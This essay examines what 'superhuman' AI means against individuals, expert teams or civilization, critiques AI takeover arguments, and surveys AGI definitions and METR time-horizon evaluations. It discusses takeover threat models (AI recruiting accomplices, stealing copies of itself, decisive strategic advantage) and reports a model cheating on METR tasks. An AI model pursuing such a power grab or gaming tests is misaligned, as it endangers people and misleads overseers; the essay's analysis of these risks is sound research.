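# Superhuman relative to whom: single people, expert teams or a whole civilization

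## The three comparisons and the power grab they are meant to predict

People who write about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often describe a future system as "superhuman" or "superintelligent", meaning that it outdoes people at mental work, but they are less careful to say which people. A program might outdo any one person, a team of specialists with a good laboratory, or the whole of human society with its libraries, factories and armies. Evidence for one of these claims is not automatically evidence for another. The difference matters most in arguments that an advanced AI could seize power, because they depend on the claim that even a great many people working together could not stop it.

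The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a well-known argument of this kind in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that if machine brains surpassed human brains in general intelligence, the fate of humankind would depend on the machines, much as the fate of gorillas now depends on humans. The most prominent recent version is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who criticize the book, say it is the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom.

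An AI is superhuman when it does better at stated tasks than a stated comparison class, meaning the humans it is compared with. Calling an AI superhuman therefore conveys very little without naming the class. The smallest of the three classes used here is a single person, usually the best in the field. An expert team is a group of specialists organized for one task, with the tools, time and money that such teams normally have. Civilization with its tools includes all living people together with their institutions, stored knowledge, industry, weapons and current AI systems.

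Software has passed the single-person test at narrow tasks without anyone losing control of a country as a result. Calculators have long been better than everyone at arithmetic. By early 2023, according to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the best language models could answer questions with more general knowledge than any living person.

### One weapon, three builders

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realized, more or less alone, that a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous amounts of energy. One exceptional person can find an idea like this, check it on paper and keep pressing others to take it seriously. But Szilard had no way to make an atomic bomb, and more thinking would not have given him the means.

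A decade later, the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, brought together a large share of the world's best physicists, who turned the idea into a design. They had to work out how much uranium or plutonium a bomb needs and how to bring the pieces together before they blow apart. This took an expert team, because no single member had the time or the range of skills to do it all.

Los Alamos could not make uranium and plutonium in the quantities it needed, so the United States built factories in other states. Bostrom writes that the Manhattan Project, which included Los Alamos, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, the vast majority of them construction workers or building operators.

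An AI better than every physicist might have found the idea behind the atomic bomb sooner, and one better than Los Alamos might have finished the design in a few weeks. To outdo the United States at the whole job, an AI would have had to mine the ore, get the factories running and fly the aircraft faster than a country at war did, perhaps while that country tried to stop it.

A new weapon might take far less industry than this. Bostrom retells Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI designs molecular machinery, sends orders to commercial laboratories, and gets one person, through payment or trickery, to mix what arrives in the post. If something like that is possible, most of the 130,000 workers would be unnecessary. The plan would still depend on civilization's laboratories and couriers, and it would have to succeed before other people with laboratories could respond.

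### Power grabs and decisive advantages

A power grab means taking control of a state, or of the world, against the will of those who already have it. An AI might do this, or people might do it using an AI. For example, a general who overthrows a government with robot soldiers has carried out a power grab, but a company that gets rich by selling a good product has not. An AI that wrecked civilization and was destroyed along with it would not have carried out a power grab either, because it would not have ruled anyone.

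In the global case, Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other things large enough to allow complete world domination. The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that such an advantage depends on who else is around, so a technology that could have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that domination may require much more than destruction, because the winner may have to be safe from attacks that others could make now or later.

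Scott Alexander, in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, thinks that the atomic bomb gave the United States this sort of advantage while it was the only country to have one, from 1945 to 1949, and that true superintelligence would do the same for its owner. He recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to strike the Soviet Union in 1947 and win outright. An online reading group on Bostrom's book had debated the same case years earlier. One participant thought that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and restocking quickly. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, found American domination plausible, but noted that the United States was already a large fraction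 of the world, and that any small group inside the bomb project would have found it hard to do the same.

Grace's remark seems to me-too-small a point until one applies it to AI.

The atomic bomb multiplied the strength of a country that already had an economy, a navy and allies. The physicists who understood the bomb best had none of these, and they worked under the control of an army that answered to an elected government.

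### Ability and power

Szilard had plenty of cognitive ability, which is what a mind can work out, but not much power, which is what it can make happen. Power also takes money, machines that act on the physical world, allies, and legal standing, meaning the right to own property, sign contracts or give orders that officials will obey.

Allies are easy to overlook when predicting a power grab. The reading group's favorite precedent was the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men with better technology defeated millions. Other participants objected that diseases the Spaniards carried accounted for much of the victory, and that many local rebels had joined them. Daniel Kokotajlo agreed about the rebels but drew the opposite lesson. He wrote that an AI could have human help too, perhaps as a strategic adviser to one faction in a world war, and might still be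 in charge afterward.

People could agree exactly on how capable an AI is and still disagree about how easily it could turn that ability into power. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that intelligence is not the same as power. A hostile AI might struggle to steal a copy of itself if AI companies tightened their security, or to start a pandemic if biology laboratories did the same. Bostrom expects such obstacles to matter less. He thinks a superintelligence's power lies in its intelligence rather than its physical means of acting, and that one pliable human accomplice would probably be enough for it to complete its secret preparations.

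The AI capability needed for a power grab could also fall if armies were automated. A commander who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers who will go along with it, and most soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians. The essay *liberty by design up to speed version* warns that a fully automated army would remove that restraint. The AI in such a coup would have to follow orders, but it might not have to outthink a good general, let alone a whole civilization.

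### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for any intellect that greatly outperforms the best current human minds across many very general fields, and he divides it into three forms. *Superintelligence 5*, another of Grace's reading-group guides, summarizes them.

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a simulated brain that runs ten thousand times as fast as a living one and could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon.
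- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects which together vastly outstrip any thinking system that now exists. It is especially good at work that divides into parts.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. It can do things that humans in practice cannot, as humans can do things that chimpanzees cannot.

The speed and quality forms are compared with a human mind, and the collective form with any current cognitive system. Bostrom is willing to count firms, countries and even humankind as a whole as such systems. A 50% increase in the world's population would fall far short of his standard for the collective form. He also argues that each form could in time develop the technology to create the other two. That may be right, but other people can act in the meantime.

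### Where the comparison changes

In their introduction, Yudkowsky and Soares say they are concerned about AI that is "smarter than any living human, smarter than humanity collectively". This phrase compares the AI first with a single person and then with civilization. Shortly afterwards, they return to the first comparison when they define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that "exceeds every human at almost every mental task".

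An AI that only just meets this definition is a better chemist than any single chemist and a better strategist than any single general. It may or may not be smarter than all the chemists and generals together, with their staffs and equipment.

Kraus quotes both descriptions and joins them with the word "Thus", inferring from an AI smarter than humanity collectively to one that exceeds every human. If an AI beats civilization at a task, it also beats each person at it, because civilization could always have given the task to its best person. The reverse inference, from beating each person to beating everyone together, needs a separate argument.

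Yudkowsky and Soares do argue for it, and they may have meant both phrases as a loose picture of one very advanced machine. According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6*, the chapter titled "We'd Lose" covers how AI could beat humanity in a fight. Among the reasons Kraus reports are that chips switch far faster than neurons fire, that an AI could copy itself in minutes, and that it could find strategies in areas of science people do not yet understand. Readers can examine these reasons, but they never reach them if they rely on the definition alone. That may be part of what annoyed the reviewer in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, who accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of smuggling their conclusion into the definition of intelligence.

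The same shift occurs in MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), the institute's own account of its position. It opens with AI "more capable than any human" and then defines ASI as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. But one person has hardly any military capacity, which belongs to states. Its evidence for rapid progress includes AlphaGo Zero, which took three days to go from knowing nothing about the board game Go to outplaying any human. Go is played one against one, so that example compares AI with single people.

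Bostrom's gorilla example raises the same difficulty. The gorillas' fate depends on people who have roads, rifles and laws. Bostrom says that technological civilization would be impossible without humanity's advantage in collective intelligence. He also credits the individual brain, because small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers already have many of the abilities that set humans apart.

### The argument in premises

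Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Unless governments stop the work, somebody will use something like present methods to build an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task.
2. An AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task is smarter than humanity collectively. **[This step needs support.]**
3. An AI smarter than humanity collectively would win a conflict with humanity.
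4. Present methods would give such an AI goals that bring it into conflict with humanity.
5. So, unless governments stop the work, an AI will take control from humanity, and everyone will die.

The comparison class changes at premise 2, and nothing in premise 1 justifies the change. Expert teams are not in the list, although they do much of the hardest human work, including weapons design. Premise 3 moves the argument from ability to power, so money, machines, allies and legal standing become relevant. Premise 4 is about alignment, the problem of getting an AI's goals to match what people want. It is not needed when the danger is people using an AI to seize power, because those people already have the motive.

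Anyone who has to judge an argument of this kind can take the questions in this order:

1. Which comparison class does the claim name, and at which tasks?
2. What shows that the AI beats that class? A win over single experts is not yet a win over an expert team, and neither is a win over civilization.
3. If the conclusion needs a larger class than the evidence covers, what closes the gap? Candidates include the number of copies, their speed and how well they work together.
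4. What would this particular power grab require, in ability and in power, and who would be resisting it?
5. How far should the answers move an estimate of the risk?

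## How to tell which comparison a claim makes

A comparison between an AI and humans depends on how much time and which tools the humans have, as well as on whether they are one person, an expert team or a whole civilization. Fifty engineers with two years will usually get further than ten thousand with an afternoon, and either group will do better with computers than without. Seven questions cover most of what a claim of superhuman ability can leave out.

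1. Against whom? A chess program that beats the average adult may lose to every serious club player.
2. How many people, and do they work together? Beating a thousand chemists one after another is different from beating a thousand chemists who share a laboratory.
3. How long do the people have, and how long have they prepared? Grace, in *Superintelligence 5*, notes that a company like the retailer Target is slow compared with the people in it. It may spend months working out how to handle shoplifters, but when somebody pockets a pack of gum, Target responds only as fast as the nearest employee.
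4. With which tools? People with search engines, software and current AI systems are harder to beat than people with pencils.
5. At what cost? If an AI needs half of a country's computers to match one lawyer, it has matched the lawyer, but nobody can run a law firm on it.
6. On which tasks? Bats already beat people at interpreting sonar, in an example of Bostrom's that *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes.
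7. By one instance of the AI or by many? An instance is one running copy of the program.

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo (2023), then a researcher at OpenAI, gave better than even odds that by the end of 2025 AI would beat any human at writing down effective multi-step plans for the real world. This compares AI with a single person, but Ngo did not say how long that person has, which software they may use or how much the AI may cost to run. The quality of the plans is averaged across tasks from a wide range of fields. His example is planning for all the businesses that have hired the consulting firm McKinsey. He also doubted that writing plans gets anyone very far, because the best plan is often to try something, see what happens and try again.

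### "Any human" and the best human in each field

Ngo's forecast was controversial, and he explained that he meant beating any human across many domains, not beating the best human in each domain. People use "better than any human" for both. The difference is whether the comparison keeps the same person across domains or picks the best person in each.

The claim could mean that, whichever person you choose, the AI does better than that person in most fields. Or it could mean that in most fields the AI does better than everybody. In the invented scores below, out of 100, the AI meets the first standard but not the second.

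| | Chemistry | Law | Strategy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 80 | 75 | 70 | 75 |
| Chemist | 95 | 40 | 30 | 55 |
| Lawyer | 35 | 90 | 55 | 60 |
| General | 25 | 40 | 85 | 50 |

The AI beats each of the three people in two of the three fields, and its average is well above any of theirs, but it is not the best in any field. If each person took their own field, their scores would average 90, so as a team they would beat the AI.

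Let A(f) be the AI's score in field f and h(f) be person h's score in that field. The averaged version of the first test requires the mean of A(f) over all fields to be higher than the mean of h(f) for every person h. The field-by-field test requires A(f) to be higher than the largest h(f) in every field. An AI that passes the field-by-field test also passes the averaged one, but the table shows that an AI can pass the averaged test and fail the field-by-field one. An AI that scored 96 in all three columns would still have beaten only people working alone.

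The order doesn't matter if a claim covers every person and every task without exception, but it does once "every task" becomes "most tasks" or "almost every task", even if the exceptions are few. Suppose an AI beats each person at 99% of tasks, but each person is still better than the AI at the 1% they know best. If a hundred specialists each had a different 1%, together they would cover every task, and the AI would not be the best at any of them. Such an AI could fit Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of ASI as AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, though this is surely not what they have in mind.

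### Definitions based on individuals

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the oldest of these definitions in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted on organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* page). The words "all" and "any" mean that the machine has to beat the best person at every intellectual activity, but the comparison is still with one person at a time.

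Good then argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". I think this argument has a gap, because hardly anyone designs a modern computer alone. Bostrom (1998) mentions in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that producing a new chip took about 400 engineers at the time. A machine that surpasses any one of them has not necessarily surpassed all 400 working together, and the explosion requires it to do at least as well as the people who currently do the job. Perhaps a machine that can "far surpass" any one person could also match the team, or perhaps many copies of it could form a team of their own, but Good's definition does not establish either.

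In the same paper, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that is much better than the most able people in nearly all fields, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. He explicitly excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, he wrote, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. For instance, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. By 2014 he was willing to treat firms and countries as cognitive systems, but his earlier remark still shows that a larger comparison class is not harder to beat at every task, since a crowd can rarely improve on its quickest member when a task takes seconds.

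Percentiles make the comparison with individuals more exact. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, rates AI systems on a scale called Levels of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI). A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms 100% of humans. The comparison includes only people who have the relevant skill, so a test of written English leaves out adults who are not fluent in it. To be rated at a given level as a general system, an AI has to reach that level on most cognitive tasks. The paper calls a general system at the top level artificial superintelligence (ASI).

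The scale suits companies that want to describe a product whose abilities are uneven. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots "Competent" at short essays and simple coding but "Emerging", the lowest level, at most other tasks. They expected that a system would have to pass a very high share of tasks, short of 100%, but left open the exact share, which tasks belong on the list, and whether the humans it is compared with may use AI tools. They suggested judging whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology, because that is the realistic alternative.

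A scale that rates AI systems by the percentage of humans they outperform stops at 100%, so an AI slightly better than the best chemist gets the same rating as one that could outdo all the world's chemists working together. This is a problem when the scale is used in an argument about power grabs.

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has no such ceiling. The group defines top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A reader of the group's blog objected that this means little until somebody defines "virtually". Under the group's working test, a TED-AI given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them using half of the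 country's AI computing power.

This test covers time, cost and tasks better than most definitions do. It is less useful for assessing a power grab, because it counts only remote jobs, which leaves out soldiers and laboratory technicians, and the missing 5% could include some of the skills that matter most.

The project's bar for ASI is higher. The gap between the AI and the best humans must be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, which puts an ASI three times as far above the median professional as the best human is. The forecasters measure these gaps in standard deviations, a unit of how widely people's abilities spread around the average. On a bell curve, someone who is one in a million is about 4.75 standard deviations above the median, so an ASI would have to be about 14.25 above it. Fewer than one person in 10^45 would be that good, which is why the forecasters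 suggest imagining people drawn from parallel Earths. They also define the median professional as the median if everyone who took the SAT, an American college entrance exam, had trained for the job. Otherwise the bar would depend on how many people work in each profession.

The formula gives a precise distance from the best human, but nobody has seen a mind at 14 standard deviations or knows how many ordinary experts would equal one. For programming, the AI Futures Project compares AI with a team instead. Its "Automated Coder" has to replace an AI company's entire coding staff, using 5% of the company's computing power.

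### Definitions based on operators and groups

Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, a page on a reference site where Yudkowsky wrote about AI alignment, compares an AI with the people who build or run it, in one field at a time. Most of its examples come from chess. In 1966 computers were strictly infrahuman compared with a human master, because they could do nothing the master could not. By 1986 they were merely infrahuman, meaning they were clearly weaker but could sometimes surprise a master. Just before 1996 they played about as well as exceptionally strong humans, and by 2006 they were superhuman, meaning they always won. By about 2016 they were roughly efficient, meaning human advice no longer improved their play. The scale ends with optimal play, which computers had reached in checkers by 2007.

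The steps do not always come in this order. People can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a machine that plays it optimally is not superhuman. An AI could also be far better than people at a complicated game and still make occasional mistakes that a human master would spot.

The scale helps people supervise an AI by indicating when the AI's tactics may start to surprise them. But "superhuman" on this scale means relative to the supervisors, not to humanity as a whole. The same program could be superhuman compared with the staff of a small company and par-human compared with a national laboratory.

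Yudkowsky does make the larger comparison in a companion page, *Superintelligent* (2016). He requires a superintelligence to be, in every cognitive domain, either optimal or better than all humans by a significant margin. He adds that its estimates should be efficient relative to "every human and human group", so that nobody could predict which way they will be wrong. This second requirement covers groups of any size, but it applies only to judgments, so a country that could not improve on an AI's estimates might still have more factories.

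Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of an online essay, comes close to confusing a group's combined abilities with the amount of work the group can do. It defines "full" AGI as AI that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and compares this with the combined intelligence of large collections of top experts. It asks readers to imagine the ten most capable people they know rolled into one. Such an AI would get the top score in each column of the invented table, but that would not show that it could get as much done in a week as ten people working side by side. The essay reserves "superintelligence" for AI that outperforms collective human expertise, which is a comparison with people working together as a group.

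### Ngo's framework

Ngo's terms specify how much time the human experts have and how many of them there are. A t-AGI is a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who are given time t to do the task. A one-second AGI has to recognize objects in pictures and tell whether sentences are grammatical. A one-hour AGI has to sit exams and do most of the tasks in office jobs, and a one-month AGI has to found a startup or write a new operating system. A one-year AGI has to do basically everything, because people can nearly always break longer projects into parts. In 2023 Ngo rated existing systems as one-second AGIs that were close to being one-minute AGIs.

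A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n humans working together on tasks for time t. A (t,1)-AGI is not quite the same as a t-AGI, because it has to beat any individual and not just most experts. All three comparison classes fit on this scale. Los Alamos would be a few thousand people working for a little over two years. Ngo typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which is a comparison with everyone alive.

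This seems the best notation available for stating a claim clearly, although it doesn't cover tools. Ngo also deliberately left out how many copies of the AI run and for how long. He suggested that the principled measure would be the fraction of the world's computing power the copies need, but expected that an AI able to do a task at all would almost always need only a negligible fraction. One reader proposed adding the AI's electricity use and running time to the notation, but Ngo was more interested in counting the calculations.

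Another reader pointed out that 8 billion people cannot really collaborate on a task for a year. If all of them had to take part, a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI might be easier to build than one that beats a good laboratory. The natural fix is to let the group choose which members work, so that a larger group never does worse than a smaller one inside it.

Google DeepMind researchers adopted this rule in June 2026, in a definition of ASI much more demanding than the company's 2023 one. They count the best that a large, well-coordinated group could achieve, whether through one brilliant member or a team of the ideal size. On virtually all tasks, their ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it must finish in a tenth of the time or less. It may consist of millions of instances.

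The human experts in this comparison have only the technology of 2010. Without a limit like this, they could in principle build an ASI and ask it for the answer. The limit makes sense for a definition, but people resisting an AI in a conflict would have the technology of their own day, including other AI systems.

It is hard to say whether this bar is higher or lower than Ngo's. His 8 billion people have roughly 10,000 to 80,000 times as many working years in total, but most of them are not experts, and ten years leaves time for work that must be done in sequence, such as a long series of experiments. The Google DeepMind comparison is with an enormous expert team, while Ngo's is with everyone.

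### What experts bring to a short task

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that Ngo's comparison doesn't count the time people have already spent learning. The physicist Edward Witten could answer many questions about string theory in one second, using intuitions built up over years. Byrnes himself once spent a month or two puzzling over how to think about a new kind of lidar, a device that measures distance with lasers. After that, if someone suggested a weaker laser, he could immediately list the consequences, even if the question had never come up before. His answer depended on months of learning that nobody had published. Byrnes suggested that, to make the comparison fair, the human should start out knowing only things that appear several times on the internet.

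Ngo answered that the framework already covers this. An AI needs to be a one-month AGI to do a month of original lidar research. Testing the AI only on the questions an expert has been studying is unfair, because the AI would probably know things about lidar in general that the expert does not.

Byrnes then proposed letting the expert choose the question, because people who want to make money, do science or take over the world can choose where to explore. Witten could pose a question that no AI could hope to answer, and answer it himself. Ngo replied that an AI could equally pose a question that no human could answer in one second. Byrnes thought this was cheating, since the AI could not answer Witten's question however long it had. Ngo thought the unequal time was the whole point, because the framework compares what an AI can do in any amount of time with what humans can do in a limited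 time.

They partly had different uses in mind. Ngo wanted a measure of AI progress, and it is reasonable not to let one expert's private specialty decide that. In a power grab, though, the AI may face experienced opponents. The engineers who defend a computer network may have run it for ten years, and they will use that knowledge from the first minute of an attack. An AI that beats equally talented newcomers in an hour might not beat them. Preparation can help the AI too, and the AI Futures Project's test gives it three months to prepare. A claim about a contest should therefore state how much preparation each side has had.

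Other readers asked how to classify an AI that is at the one-second level on some tasks and the one-day level on others. One suggested using its level on "most cognitive tasks", but people would still have to agree on a list of tasks. This standard also ignores the exceptions, and a power grab may depend on one of them.

### The definitions side by side

| Definition | Humans in the comparison | Their time and tools | Tasks | The AI's copies and cost |
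|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine, 1965 | Any one person | Not stated | All intellectual activities | Not stated |
| Bostrom's superintelligence, 2014 | The best human minds; for the collective form, any current cognitive system | Not stated | Many very general fields | Many smaller intellects in the collective form; cost not stated |
| Arbital's "superhuman" | The AI's own operators | Not stated | One field at a time | Not stated |
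| Yudkowsky's superintelligence, 2016 | All humans; for estimates, every human group too | Not stated | All cognitive domains | Not stated |
| ASI in Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Every skilled individual | Tools left open | Most cognitive tasks | Not stated |
| Ngo's superintelligence, 2023 | 8 billion people working together | One year; tools not stated | Tasks that fit in the year | Set aside |
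| Keep the Future Human's superintelligence | Collective human expertise | Not stated | All domains | Not stated |
| AI Futures Project's TED-AI, 2025 | Top human experts | Not stated | Virtually all cognitive tasks; in the test, 95% of US remote jobs | Any 10% of those jobs on half of US AI computing power |
| AI Futures Project's ASI, 2025 | The best humans, exceeded by twice their lead over the median professional | Not stated | As for TED-AI | A large technology company's resources |
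| Google DeepMind's ASI, 2026 | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Ten years; technology of 2010 | Virtually all tasks | Up to millions of instances; cost not stated |

The column for time and tools is the emptiest, although people resisting an AI would care a great deal about both.

The table also shows that "ASI" conveys little without a definition. An AI might be slightly better than the best specialist at every cognitive task and have enough computing power to do many jobs at once. Morris and colleagues would call it an ASI, but the AI Futures Project would call it a TED-AI, far short of ASI. Under Google DeepMind's 2026 definition, its status would depend on whether many copies of it, working together, could outdo tens of thousands of experts. Two people who forecast different dates for ASI may therefore agree about which machines will exist and when.

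## How to test an AI against single experts

Single experts are the easiest group to test an AI against, because a researcher can hire some, give them and the AI the same task, and compare the results. The experts' measured performance is called a human baseline. It holds only for the conditions they worked under, including their time, tools and pay.

### Making a human baseline

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, built an early test of this kind, RE-Bench, from seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. The RE-Bench paper reports 71 attempts by 61 experts, who had eight hours for each attempt. 82% of the attempts scored above zero, and 24% matched or beat METR's strong reference solutions.

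A model that exactly matched the reference solution on every problem would have done better than about three-quarters of the attempts. That might be all a company needs to know when deciding whether to hire another engineer. But about a quarter of the attempts were as good or better, so the model would not have exceeded every human. Even a model that beat all 61 experts would have beaten only a small sample of the people in the field.

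How people are paid affects the result, because someone on a fixed hourly rate has little reason to hurry. In its later work on how long tasks take, METR paid people extra for speed or success, but some still gave up, handed in wrong answers or ran out of time.

Human testers usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI. This makes the comparison fair, but it can leave out AI help that they would have at work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight. If this held for other tasks, a baseline recorded with the older model would make the work seem to take nearly twice as long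 as it now does.

Many tests lack a human baseline that could support a strong claim. In July 2026, METR noted that most of the good benchmarks for improving AI training methods have either no human score or one based on only 8 or 40 hours of work. These benchmarks can't show that an AI beats an expert who has six months.

### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, rates tasks by how long they take people, then finds the task length at which an AI starts to fail.

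1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a computer can check.
2. It hires professionals in those fields, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can.
3. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.
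4. It runs the AI six times on each task, and human reviewers look at runs in which the AI may have cheated.
5. It fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the length of the task.

The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%. If h is the 50% horizon and t the length of a task, the predicted odds of success are e^(β × log₂(h/t)), where β sets how steeply success falls. Each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average β on the original tasks at roughly 0.6, so the odds of failure rise about 1.8 times per doubling. For a model with a 50% horizon of five hours, that slope gives these predictions:

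| Time an expert needs | Predicted chance that the AI succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1.5 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2.5 hours | 65% |
| 5 hours | 50% |
| 10 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours | 14% |

The same model is a fairly reliable substitute for an expert who has an hour, but a poor one for an expert who has a week. The top row shows only what the formula implies. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks would ruin the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, even a perfect AI could not reach 99%.

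A five-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, though people often take it to mean that the AI works by itself for five hours. When AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out a task) succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. The 50% chance of success is an average, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours. It always failed at another third, and its results varied on the rest, so running it again would have helped with only some of its failures.

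### How far the measure reaches in 2026

In January 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, or a little over five hours. Its estimate for Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards, was about 12 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI quoted METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." His colleague Ajeya Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

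Few of the tasks were still hard for the models. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR eventually warned that any measurement above 16 hours on this set is unreliable. If a model passes almost every task, the results can't show whether its horizon is twenty hours or two hundred.

On November 20, 2026, METR released an update with much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on this update, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, compared with five hours in January. It also reports that the length of task leading models can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months. But the work week is mainly an expert estimate, as are most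 of the human times in the new set, because few people have done the tasks. In the January set, too, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Cheating also complicates these tests. In June 2026, METR could not settle on a horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, because the model had cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert, the horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of these estimates robust. The first seems the most sensible for judging whether an AI could replace an employee, since an employer does not want faked results. But an AI that gets around the rules of a test may be showing an ability that matters in a power grab.

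### Work that a computer cannot mark

A program either passes its checks or fails them, but most professional work has no such checks, so someone competent has to read it and decide whether it is good enough.

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, tested six models in late 2026 on real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Unlike METR's baseline, this standard does not depend on timing anyone. The test is whether Epoch would accept the work from a colleague, which is close to what an employer wants to know, but it also reflects the expectations of one small organization.

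METR's November update also included some work of this kind. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The gap may be closing, since Faisal writes that METR rated Opus 5.5's work on test design "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. There are too few such tasks to support a trend line like the one for software.

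These results make it hard to say that the best models of late 2026 exceed every human at almost every mental task. The same models could still be good at something dangerous, since a model can be a poor judge of philosophy but very good at breaking into computers.

### A newcomer or someone who knows the project

METR's testers are skilled but start out knowing nothing about the particular project. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors, and says its time estimates are probably longer than an expert would need in their normal job. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an AI can do what an engineer who has maintained the same system for years does in a day.

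Companies' own records give some idea of how much this matters. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the research tasks staff give them that would take a person two to four hours. By the formula above, a model with a horizon of 40 hours should finish about 90% of three-hour tasks. Some of the agents may not have run on OpenAI's best model, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

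OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The AI works alone in METR's test, so OpenAI's success rates may make agents look more capable than METR's would.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap discredits the time-horizon charts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares horizons at 80% success. The internal figures are about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. He finds that estimates based on METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

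Naam got the longer figures by converting the models' scores on Epoch's capabilities index into METR horizons, rather than from METR's direct measurements. The conversion adds some uncertainty. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how long a task would take a person and whether the agent succeeded. Employees sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, which lowers the success rate at every task length. This especially affects an 80% horizon, because if a fifth of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent could barely reach 80%.

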